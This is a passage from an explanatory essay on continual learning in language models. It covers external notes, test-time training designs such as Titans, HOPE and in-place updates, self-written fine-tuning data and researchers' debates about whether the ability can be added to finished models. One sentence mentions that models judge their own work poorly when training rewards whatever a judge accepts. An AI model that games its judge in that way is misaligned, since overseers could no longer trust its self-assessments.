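
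Lambert's position also requires that models can use good context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that couldn't have appeared in pretraining, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an imaginary product, and set 1,899 tasks that depended on it. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The marking was strict, since an answer had to meet every requirement on a checklist, and today's models are a good deal stronger. Still, perfect retrieval would not have helped with any of these failures, because the text already contained everything a model needed. The models also did worse at working out a rule from data than at applying a rule stated in the text.

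The results suggest that external memory works well for facts, preferences, procedures and programs, which a model can write down in one session and use in another. It helps less with judgement that comes from many cases, such as an editor's sense of which clip will interest an audience. No experiment here shows that such judgement can never be put into text, and better models will get more out of the same notes, but some of it may still have to be trained into the weights.

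### Paid work and Patel's change of mind

How much economically useful work depends on such judgement is a separate question. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. It measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

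That is a large change in 13 months, and it came without continual learning in the weights. It supports the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's claim, made in reply to Patel in 2025, that on most useful tasks agents were failing because they got confused or acted badly, not because they couldn't learn on the job. But freelance projects suit today's models because the client supplies a written brief and the files, and the job ends on delivery. The index doesn't measure whether an agent's tenth project for a client is better than its first, which an employer would want to know.

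Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Patel doesn't think it has been solved. In late November, he called it totally wrong to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is still a change of mind, because earlier in 2026 he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now thinks even 2027 is plausible. His reasons have little to do with memory. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Patel argues that AI research resembles the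 kind of mathematics in which AI has done so well, because a lab can measure whether an idea works and a persistent system can try many ideas.

Patel still doesn't think notes are enough, but he expects automated research to find what is missing. One measure he proposes of its progress is how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, which people still do much faster than AI. Lambert (2026) partly agrees in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, which will make experiments far easier. But he doubts the experiments will produce models "dramatically different in nature" from today's.

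## Weights that change during use

Experience that doesn't fit into notes has to be stored in a model's weights. Test-time training does this by updating some of the weights while the model is in use, with the text it is reading as the training data. Several teams have added this mechanism to existing models with little extra training. So far this has mostly improved recall within one long input, which is a much narrower ability than learning on the job.

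### A memory that corrects itself

The simplest version stores information in a grid of numbers, the matrix $M$. As in attention, each piece of information has a key $k$, which identifies it, and a value $v$, which is its content. To look something up, the model multiplies the matrix by the key, and the product $Mk$ should come out close to $v$. To store something, it applies the update

$$M \leftarrow (1-a)\,M - b\,(Mk - v)\,k^\top$$

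The error $Mk - v$ is the difference between what the memory returns for this key and what it should return. Multiplying the error by $k^\top$ confines the correction to the part of the matrix that this key reads. The step size $b$ sets how much of the error a single write removes. The forgetting rate $a$ is the share of the old contents that each write erases.

When $a$ is zero, the formula is one step of ordinary training by gradient descent on half the squared error. Jaber and Jaber use this version, known as the delta rule, in their Memoir model. Basic linear attention adds $vk^\top$ to its running total regardless of what the total already contains. The delta rule adds only the correction, so the memory doesn't change when it already returns a fact correctly.

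A small example can be worked by hand. Take a memory with two rows and two columns, all zeros, and set $b = 1$ and $a = 0$. The first key is $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and its value is $v_1 = (1, 0)$. The empty memory returns $(0, 0)$, so the error is $(-1, 0)$ and the update gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Looking up $k_1$ now returns $(1, 0)$, as it should. With a step size of 0.5, it would have returned $(0.5, 0)$, then $(0.75, 0)$ after a second write.

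Now store the value $v_2 = (0, 1)$ under the key $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, but they overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Before the write, the memory returns $(0.6, 0)$ for $k_2$, which has leaked over from the first fact. The error is therefore $(0.6, -1)$, and the update gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Looking up $k_2$ returns exactly $(0, 1)$, but looking up $k_1$ now returns $(0.64, 0.6)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, which is nearly as close to the second value as to the first. Storing the second fact has badly damaged the first. This is called interference, and catastrophic forgetting is the same thing on a larger scale. If the second key had been $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the first, the first fact would not have changed. However, a two-by-two memory has room for only two keys at right angles, and a long text needs more than even a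 large memory can hold.

The damage occurs even though the matrix has room for both facts. A matrix with the rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ would return both values exactly, and the update would converge to it if the two facts were stored alternately. Each further round of storing both removes 64% of the remaining error. Ordinary pretraining benefits from this because it mixes its texts and returns to every subject repeatedly, whereas a model in use receives one subject after another, often only once.

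In *Mem-TTT*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed the effect in robot memory. They wrote 128 observations in a row into a small network and tested how well it recalled the early ones. Its recall eventually became worse than that of a network with nothing written to it.

Deliberate forgetting helps make room for new facts. If $a$ is 0.1, an older fact keeps 35% of its strength after ten writes under unrelated keys. But a constant rate fades important and trivial facts equally, so most designs have the model compute new values for $a$ and $b$ as it reads.

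### From a matrix to a language model

*Titans* (2025), by Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google, replaces the matrix with a small neural network. Attention handles the recent text, and the network stores the more distant past. Larger errors produce larger updates, so surprising events change the network more. Momentum carries part of each update into the next, which helps the network store what follows a surprise. *Decision Titan* (2026) describes three ways to attach the network: its output can give attention extra context, it can run beside attention and adjust the result, or it can form a layer of its own.

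Training before release determines the keys, the values and the memory's starting weights through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the memory updates itself while reading a text, just as it will in use. In the outer loop, ordinary training adjusts everything else so that those updates lead to better predictions. Researchers call this meta-learning because the model is learning how to learn.

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) removed attention from a small transformer, so that it could see only the latest token, and let it update its feed-forward weights as it read. With ordinary training, which didn't prepare it for these updates, the model predicted text only slightly better than the same network with no updates. When they used an outer loop to train it to do well after updating, it came close to a transformer with full attention.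 Switching on learning in a finished model is therefore unlikely to achieve much without preparing the model first, and the question for retrofits is whether a short period of further training is enough.

In their full design, the model continues its pretraining exercise, predicting the next token, on the text in front of it, with no separate memory for storing keys and values. After every 1,000 tokens or so, it updates the feed-forward components in the last quarter of its layers. Attention covers the most recent 8,000 tokens. To protect older knowledge, each layer that changes also has a second feed-forward component that stays fixed.

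*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reuses parts of existing models. It lets the last matrix in some feed-forward blocks change during use and leaves attention unchanged. These matrices act as a memory that stores information about the tokens that come next. Many earlier designs taught the memory to reproduce the current token, which is of little use for prediction. With the new design, if a text says "the supplier is Hobbs", a later mention of "the supplier is" should help the model recall "Hobbs".

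*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes HOPE, a design that uses fast and slow weights to counter forgetting. HOPE replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. When new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it. HOPE also includes a version of Titans that adjusts how it produces its own keys, values and step sizes.

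Ye and colleagues keep the chains of updates short. Their memory summarizes four observations, then starts again. It merges four summaries into one, and later four of those, so 64 observations pass through only a few levels of updates. They train it by asking what happened at a given moment, rather than by rewarding the robot's success. In a test of whether the memory could pick out the right past scene, accuracy was 7.2% with no training, 5.2% after training it to predict actions, and 16.8% after training it to recall the past.

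The table compares these designs and Titan-Llama, the small memory that Pan and Behrouz attached to a frozen Llama model. For the retrofits, the training column shows only the added training.

| Design | Starting point | Training | Compared with | Result | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titans* | Random weights, 1.3 billion | 100 billion tokens | Transformer of the same size and data | 56.8 against 53.4 on language and common-sense tests | Poorer recall of exact strings |
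| HOPE, from Behrouz and colleagues | Random weights, 1.3 billion | 100 billion tokens | The same transformer | 58.0 against 53.4 | Poorer recall of exact strings |
| End-to-end, from Tandon and colleagues | Random weights, 3 billion | 164 billion tokens | Transformer with full attention | Better prediction, and 2.7 times as fast at reading 128,000 tokens | Training 3.4 times slower on short texts |
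| In-place, from Feng and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 35 billion tokens | Same model with the same extra training | 77.0 against 74.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens | Little extra time or memory |
| HOPE's memory on Llama, from Behrouz and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion, and a 3-billion version | 15 billion tokens | Same model with the same extra training | More accurate on three classification tests | Higher memory use |
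| Titan-Llama, from Pan and Behrouz | Frozen Llama, 1 billion | 1 billion tokens, plus fine-tuning | Original model with full attention | 40.5 against 43.3 on questions about long texts | Some loss of accuracy, for 31% less time per token |
| Mem-TTT, from Ye and colleagues | Robot model GR00T N1.7, 3 billion | 40,000 training steps | Same model and training, no memory | 79.9% against 23.4% on memory tasks | About 8 milliseconds per write |

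### Models trained with changing weights

The designs that started from random weights were better than ordinary transformers at predicting text but worse at finding exact details in it. In a test by Behrouz and colleagues, models had to find a long random identifier in 16,000 tokens of text. The transformer succeeded 41% of the time, HOPE 25% and Titans 21%. The gap was wider in the end-to-end work, where the model with changing weights found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time and the full-attention model found it 99% of the time.

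Compressing a long text into a fixed amount of memory loses details, as it does in linear attention. Tandon and colleagues consider this acceptable because people also retain what they understood from a lecture long after forgetting its first word. An assistant that has to remember an account number would still need external memory or attention.

The early results also call for some caution. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce. The scores in the table come from Behrouz and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the Titans team, so they are not independent.

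One advantage may come only from extensive training with the mechanism. The end-to-end model predicted text better than the full-attention model even in the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update. Tandon and colleagues explain that an ordinary model's weights must suit everything that might come later in the text, while their model's weights only have to suit the next stretch because they will then change. A retrofit that trains all the weights might gain this advantage, but one that leaves the old weights frozen can't.

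### Finished models with changing weights

The retrofits used very little training. Feng and colleagues trained an existing Alibaba model on 35 billion more tokens, roughly 0.1% of the about 36 trillion used to pretrain it. Behrouz and colleagues used 15 billion tokens, a similar fraction of Llama 3's pretraining. Both teams also gave an unmodified copy of their model the same extra training, so better data can't explain the gains.

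The in-place method's gains are modest but consistent. On RULER, the modified Qwen model was half a point behind at 4,000 tokens, 4.4 points ahead at 64,000 and 2.2 points ahead at 128,000. The method also raised the scores of an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model at every length tested. But the larger Qwen's lead at 64,000 tokens shrank from 2.7 points to 1.2 when both versions used a standard technique for extending the context window, so that simpler technique could provide some of the same gain.

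HOPE's retrofit assigned different update speeds to Llama's existing feed-forward blocks. With the step size close to zero, the modified model behaves almost like the original, which makes it a safe starting point. In one test, models learned to translate from two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, using material in their context. An unmodified Llama did reasonably well with one language at a time, but its performance collapsed when it learned them one after the other. The version with three extra levels of memory nearly maintained its single-language performance.

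Titan-Llama depends more on its original attention layers than its headline results suggest. Pan and Behrouz left full attention in all but four layers. When they limited attention in every layer to short stretches of text, leaving the memory as the only link to earlier text, accuracy on questions about long medical records fell from 40.8% to 32.3%. This version still scored about twice the 15.8% that the model scored without the memory, but it could no longer reliably retrieve information from earlier stretches on RULER.

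The robot results are the most striking because the original models had almost no memory. GR00T N1.7 acts on what its cameras currently show, so once cups cover the blocks, it has no information about which block is under which cup. With the added memory, it succeeded at least 99% of the time on four of the benchmark's nine tasks. On a real two-armed robot, the average success rate across four tasks rose from 33.5% to 77.8%. Ye and colleagues checked that the robot was using its memory by replacing the memory's contents with those from an unrelated episode. The robot moved as smoothly as before, but towards the objects needed in that other episode.

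Storing past video frames can still work better than learned memory. On a second benchmark, with a different robot model, Mem-TTT raised the success rate from 18.3% to 34.7%, compared with 22.0% for an earlier test-time training method. A system that kept 32 frames from the episode's video reached 44.5%, though its training also updated more of the model. Its lead was largest on tasks that required the robot to copy a demonstration, where the exact sequence matters.

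### Whether adding it later is as good

None of these teams trained the same model both ways, though two came close, so nobody knows how much of the benefit a retrofit captures. Feng and colleagues also trained models with 4 billion weights from scratch on 120 billion tokens. In those models, the mechanism added 5.7 points on RULER at 8,000 tokens, compared with 1.5 points for the retrofit. But the ordinary model trained from scratch scored only 38.1, while the retrofit's baseline scored 94.1, so the retrofit had far less room to improve.

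Behrouz and colleagues also tested HOPE both as a retrofit and trained from scratch, but the two designs differ. The Llama retrofit kept ordinary attention and used only HOPE's blocks that update at different speeds. It left out the part that adjusts its own keys and values, which would have had to replace the attention layers. Removing the blocks with different speeds from the full design lowered its average reasoning score by 0.8 points, while holding fixed the way it computes values lowered the score by 3. So the retrofit may have included the part that was easier to add rather than the part that helped most.

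Pan and Behrouz list Titan-Llama's results beside those of systems trained with changing weights from the start, and Titan-Llama's look far better. It found every passkey in 32,000 tokens, while the end-to-end model found 24%. But the end-to-end figures match those Tandon and colleagues reported for a model three times as large that had no full attention in any layer. Titan-Llama still had full attention in most layers, which probably explains its strong exact recall.

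Tandon and colleagues expect their method could start from an ordinary pretrained transformer, and they recommend trying this because it would confine the slow form of training to a small part of the total. If they are right, a lab would have a practical reason to add the mechanism late even when building a new model. A fair test would be to train several copies of one model on the same data, introducing the changing weights at the beginning, halfway through or near the end. Until someone does this at a reasonable size, the evidence supports only the conclusion that existing models can gain some useful memory this way with about a thousandth as much training as they originally received.

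### Recall and skill

Most of these experiments measure whether a model can use information from earlier in the same input. Continual learning also requires the gain to last. Feng and colleagues restore the original weights at the end of every document, and Ye and colleagues do so before every trial on the real robot, so a robot that has played the cup game a hundred times starts the next game with the same skill it had in the first. Behrouz and colleagues write that what test-time training acquires "does not persist once the current context is removed."

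A provider could save the changed weights instead of resetting them. This would be easy in principle, and some evidence supports it. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work on a robot that learned from its video stream, in which carrying the updates forward helped much more than resetting them. But a few hours of video in one setting is an easier case than a year of varied work. Interference accumulates, the model can learn mistakes along with useful lessons, and storing separate weights for each user adds to the cost of running the model.

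What the updates teach also matters. A model with changing weights could read all 2.5 million tokens of the editor's corrections from six months using the same amount of compute for each token, which isn't possible with notes in a context window. But training it to predict the corrections may teach it the subjects they mention rather than the judgement behind them. A suitable test would give the model a new article after the reset point and ask an editor whether the draft had improved. None of the experiments above includes a test like this.

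Test-time training can improve a model's skill on a single problem. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. For a hard problem, it generated easier variants, practised on them with reinforcement learning and then returned to the original. This training changed the weights to improve problem-solving rather than to store what the model had read. To make such gains last, a system must choose what to practise, keep the result and avoid damaging older skills.

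### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, introduces SEAL, a method in which a model writes the text it will be fine-tuned on. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications, and a small adapter is trained on them. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage, and reinforcement learning rewards it for writing material that leads to better answers.

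The researchers tested this on a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. Without any training on the passages, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passages raised the score only to 33.5%. Fine-tuning on material that the model wrote before the reinforcement learning raised it to 39.7%, and material it wrote afterwards raised it to 47.0%, slightly better than material from the much larger GPT-4.1. The model seems to learn a text's content better from several restatements than from the text alone.

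SEAL is a bolt-on, since it works on an existing model without changing its architecture. It is much slower than the updates described above, because testing one piece of self-written material took 30 to 45 seconds. It also didn't solve forgetting. As the researchers trained the model on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages got worse.

Jessy Lin and colleagues addressed forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They used a model with a memory layer, a large table of learned entries, of which the model reads only a few for each token. To teach the model something new, they updated only the entries it read often for the new text but rarely for ordinary text. This is like choosing keys in the two-dimensional example that hardly overlap with the existing ones.

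When the model learned a set of new facts through ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell by 89%. The score fell by 71% with a LoRA adapter and by 11% with sparse updates, although the model learned about as many new facts. Freezing the original weights, as LoRA does, doesn't prevent forgetting, because the adapter still changes how the model responds to everything else.

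The model in that experiment was pretrained with its memory layer, so the method can't simply be added to most existing models. It does suggest an intermediate route, in which labs could build large memory layers into their next models for ordinary reasons, as DeepSeek did with Engram, and later find a good way to update them. The learning method would then be an addition to existing models, although the memory layers it relies on would have come from a new training run. Both experiments mainly tested factual knowledge. SEAL did raise success on a set of simple visual puzzles from 20% to 72.5%, but the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the right training settings.

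### Models in public use

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any frontier model updates its weights from its users' conversations as they happen. In a September survey of the field, Niu and colleagues described freezing a model after training as the traditional approach and learning during use as an emerging alternative. Patel's complaint in late November that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor is also consistent with this. Labs may be testing other systems internally, and they publish few details about their most capable models.

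The answer depends partly on what counts as a weight. Some models already in public use contain layers that apply an update very similar to the one at the start of this section. For example, Kimi Linear, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in 2025, has layers based on a gated form of the delta rule. Engineers usually count the memory matrices that these layers update as state rather than weights, and the model discards them when the session ends.

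Developers also retrain models on data from their use, sometimes quickly. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, described training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions and releasing new versions several times a day. Niu and colleagues would classify this as offline training, because the improvement reaches users only through a separate training process. But when the skill is narrow and very many users give instant feedback, the few hours between collecting that feedback and releasing an improved model may be too short for the distinction to matter much to programmers.

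## Ingredients said to require training from scratch

So far, mechanisms added to finished models have improved recall much more than skill. Some researchers argue that this is because the ability to keep learning depends on how a system learned everything else, and so can't be added afterwards.

A lab has to train a new model from scratch if it can't affordably add an ingredient to an existing one. If the ingredient can be added but works better when built in from the start, the lab can release a model with it added now and design its next model around it, as DeepSeek did with sparse attention. The researchers below mostly argue that adding is impossible, but several of their reasons show only that building the ingredient in would work better.

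### Imitation and the cortex

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes the most detailed case. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never start and run a billion-dollar company without human help, whatever developers do with post-training or extra software. He expects that a new kind of AI will be able to, one that works on the same principles as the brain and needs very little computing power to train.

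Byrnes claims that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text in pretraining. Imitation lets a network pick up in months what people took centuries to work out, but it offers no obvious way past what people already know. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning, which might seem to offer one, contributes far less than imitation. A network imitating text gets a correction at every token, whereas a network practising a mathematics problem may write 10,000 tokens and then find out only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Such practice may mainly teach a model when to use methods of reasoning that it has already copied from people.

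Byrnes's claim that imitation cannot take a model past existing human knowledge is hard to reconcile with an AI system's solution of one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. The system had no earlier solution to imitate. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes had already responded to an earlier AI success in mathematics. He noted that it had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed. This response implies a much narrower limit than his original one. Imitation plus automatic checking may take a model well past human knowledge in mathematics but not in running a company, where nobody can check a decision in seconds.

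Byrnes cites the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as evidence that something better exists. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything within a lifetime. Its design has to fit into the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and computers with the same brain. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack.

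He also thinks this core doesn't work by imitation. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means, whereas a language model in training just becomes more likely to say the same thing in the same situation. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model trained without any grammatical text wouldn't.

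A small genome is weak evidence for a simple core. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the genome could hold 20 separate innovations as easily as one. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful before the next arrived. If the innovations are separate, developers might be able to add them to existing models one at a time, whereas a single indivisible core would have to replace the language model altogether.

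### A language model with parts attached

Byrnes doubts that developers could add parts of the brain to a language model. He thinks they already use the parts that would help, such as feedback loops and learning from errors in predicted reward, leaving only the cortex's own algorithm. Another reader of the essay, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions), drew the opposite conclusion. To this reader, the cortex and a transformer seem to do roughly the same thing, building a predictive model of the world, but language models lack an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex. On this view, general AI would be a language model with extra parts. Nobody knows how the cortex works, as Byrnes himself says, so neuroscience can't yet settle the question.

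In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt objects, without relying on neuroscience, that he expects any new kind of AI to exist in weaker versions first, and developers to combine those versions with language models because that would be useful sooner. Human brains may imitate less than language models do, but engineers could give a brain-like system far more imitation training than a person gets, and Greenblatt thinks this would improve its performance. Byrnes thinks the imitation would make it perform worse, arguing that a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said in the same context would interfere with her understanding.

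DeepMind's Go programs are a precedent. The original AlphaGo imitated human games before it improved by playing against itself, and it beat one of the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, used no human games and became stronger still. Imitation was a workable starting point but not the best one, which fits the weaker claim that the new ingredient works better when a model is trained from scratch. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and get a definite result from each game, which isn't possible in most jobs.

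### Can a frozen model learn to learn?

Another way to add continual learning would be to train a model on examples of learning, in the hope that it picks up the process. Byrnes argues in a post on continual learning that this can't work. Suppose one network learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights as it goes, and a transformer trains on a record of the network's first million moves. Byrnes says the transformer, with its weights now frozen, wouldn't keep improving over the next ten million moves or discover tricks that weren't in the record. To do so, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only activations, the temporary numbers it computes while it reads.

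Part of the difficulty is that a transformer's layers work in order, and what a late layer computes for one token can't go directly to an early layer for the next. A model with $L$ layers therefore gets about $L$ sequential steps before it outputs a token. If it writes $T$ tokens, it gets up to $T \times L$ steps, but after every $L$ steps only the token it just wrote is fed back to the first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers in a layer's activations can carry.

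Byrnes illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Developers train a model on text with everything related to the subject removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't solve problems that go beyond the books, because it would have to rebuild its understanding from nothing for every token it writes. A student with the same books might need months, but her brain would change as she studied, and the early chapters would become easy.

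A commenter replied that once the model had found a good explanation of a matrix, it could write it down in words that its early layers handle well, and later steps could build on that. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations and that the model's notes would just be more of the same. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote this in March 2026. The nearest evidence is CL-bench, on which leading models failed most tasks that depended on unfamiliar material but solved some. Probably few of those tasks required learning as many new concepts that build on one another as linear algebra does.

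Byrnes's argument, even if it is right, applies only to models whose weights stay fixed. If software collected a model's experiences and trained the model on them, he writes, the learning would come from that software rather than from imitation. He believes this wouldn't work, but he leaves that question outside the scope of his post. The post therefore argues against relying on notes and long contexts, but leaves open whether additions that change weights could work. One reader suggested Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026. It trains a separate network to turn a document into a small adapter almost instantly, without the usual fine-tuning. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning either.

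### Making new concepts

Byrnes's post leaves open the case of a language model that developers never stop training. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen addressed that case in 2025, after a debate with another researcher, Abram Demski. He wrote that such a model would still fall short if developers used something like today's methods and architecture. He argued that more training gives the model more partial concepts, but that it acquires them slowly and mostly finds only what is already in the data, whereas people pick up new analogies quickly, create concepts and rework the ones they have.

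Benson-Tilsen also suggests why people so often think a model is missing only one part. A person benefits from feedback because of a great deal of other mental machinery, which a language model may not have. But when people imagine losing all feedback and then getting it back, they notice how much more they could do with it, and they assume it would help a model as much.

This is a good reason to doubt that weight updates alone would be enough, but a weaker reason to start from scratch, because it doesn't identify the other machinery or show that developers couldn't add it to existing models too. Demski had also found some evidence against his earlier view that transformers were poor at representing human concepts and had to memorize many cases where a person needs one generalization. If that view were right, they shouldn't have been able to learn language from roughly as many words as a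 child hears. In the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on about that much text, models reached about the linguistic level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

Benson-Tilsen has said what would change his mind. He would be surprised if a model matched GPT-4 after training on only ten times as much text as a well-read person reads in 50 years. He would be more impressed if one produced interesting original concepts, or rediscovered something like Cantor's diagonal argument, the proof that some infinities are larger than others, without having seen it. The recent proofs of famous conjectures don't by themselves settle whether models can produce new concepts, since a proof can combine known ideas in a new way. In March 2026, Byrnes believed mathematicians agreed that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. The most impressive results have come since then,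 so that judgement needs revisiting.

### A difference of degree

Patel makes a more modest argument, about the state of engineering in 2025 rather than a limit on what is possible. In the essay with the saxophone analogy, he wrote that there is "no obvious way to slot in online, continuous learning" to language models. He considered having a model build practice tasks from a user's feedback and train on them, but thought this was too inflexible to work in general.

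Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning could work more like human learning. A person in a new job notices that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague says so, and adjusts. A provider could update a model's weights on the same kind of evidence. Today's models would benefit less than people do, because they are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for whatever the judge accepts, and because they learn less from each trial. Greenblatt thought both were differences of degree and were shrinking. He suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that providers hadn't built this into a convenient product because other improvements were easier to make.

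Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, described how such a product might develop. A lab would fine-tune on data from real jobs every week, then every day, and later replace this clumsy process with something better.

A difference of degree can still decide whether a model is useful. Suppose an editor makes 20 corrections a week and a human assistant needs 80, or four weeks' worth, to learn her taste. A model that needs ten times as many would take 40 weeks. One that needs a hundred times as many would take more than seven years, and the editor would reasonably conclude that it can't learn. If Greenblatt is right, a series of ordinary improvements could bring that multiple down from a hundred to ten without a change of approach.

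When a reader asked for evidence that the gap is shrinking, he conceded that there was no great public evidence of recent improvement in reinforcement learning algorithms. He inferred the improvement from the companies' strong incentives, the long record of efficiency gains in pretraining, and signs that stronger base models learn more from each trial.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) supports him by arguing that the gap is smaller than it looks. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, over 100,000 times as many. But the child also sees, hears and touches the things the words describe. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, roads and other people. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who disguised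 the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, keys or monsters. People finished the original game in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the disguised version, which they explored almost at random.

Byrnes accepts that people bring prior experience to driving, but replies that no known general-purpose algorithm can use such experience. If one could, developers could let it explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read for the equivalent of 18 years, then teach it to drive in 30 hours, which would be far easier than what self-driving companies do. He also points out that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent, so the large amount of sensory data can't be the main explanation. The essay's author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing but didn't expect them to look exotic,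 and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving.

### Sutton and Javed's programme

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed say most directly that an existing model won't suffice. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis: the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation. A good approximation fits the part of the world the agent is in now, and it has to change when the agent moves on. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's own body is. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet. Their brains have replaced the basis of a skill that had worked for decades, and Javed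 wants AI systems to be able to do the same.

The two founders propose a pair of changes to how networks learn. One gives every weight its own step size:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - b_i\,g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient, which measures how the error on the latest example changes with the weight $w_i$, and the step size $b_i$ sets how far that weight moves in response. Most of the step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change a few weights and leave the rest of the network's knowledge intact. The system has to learn the step sizes as well as the weights.

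The other change addresses a network's loss of variety. A network starts with random weights, which provide many half-useful features to build on, but ordinary training gradually uses them up. Continual backprop, an algorithm Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*, keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then develops those that prove useful. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithms.

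Javed doesn't think anyone could simply start updating an existing model with these methods. The methods are supposed to teach a network how to learn in future while it acquires its knowledge, and a finished model has acquired knowledge without being taught how to keep learning. He would train a new foundation model with the new algorithms. Neither he nor Sutton objects to pretraining, but both think a model should keep learning afterwards. They also don't expect to train from scratch each time. Sutton says that once an agent can keep learning, people will copy it and let the copies continue from there.

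Their reasoning shows why building these methods in from the start might work better, but not that adding them later is impossible. Developers could keep a finished model's weights and use further training to find suitable step sizes. The retrofits by Feng and colleagues and by Behrouz and colleagues similarly prepared existing models for updates during use, though only within a single input. Javed's best reply would be that a finished model spreads each piece of knowledge over so many weights that no choice of step sizes could protect it, whereas training with the new methods from the start might keep different pieces of knowledge apart. The experiment by Jessy Lin and colleagues gives this some support, because their updates did little damage in a model that had been pretrained with a separate memory layer. Sutton and Javed hope to demonstrate their methods over the next couple of years,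 so they don't yet have a large model to compare.

### Observations that would count

Each of these disputes suggests a test.

| Test | Result that would favour adding | Result that would favour new training |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold linear algebra from a model, then let it study textbooks and update its weights | It solves problems that go beyond the books | It fails, while a newly trained design succeeds |
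| Train a model on the early part of another system's learning, then freeze it | It improves well past anything in the record | It levels off at the best play it has seen |
| Use an existing model on one job for a year, with regular updates | It needs fewer and fewer corrections for new kinds of work | It improves only on work it has already practised |
| Give Sutton and Javed's methods to a finished model and to an identical one with random weights | Both keep learning about equally well | Only the model that started from random weights keeps learning |

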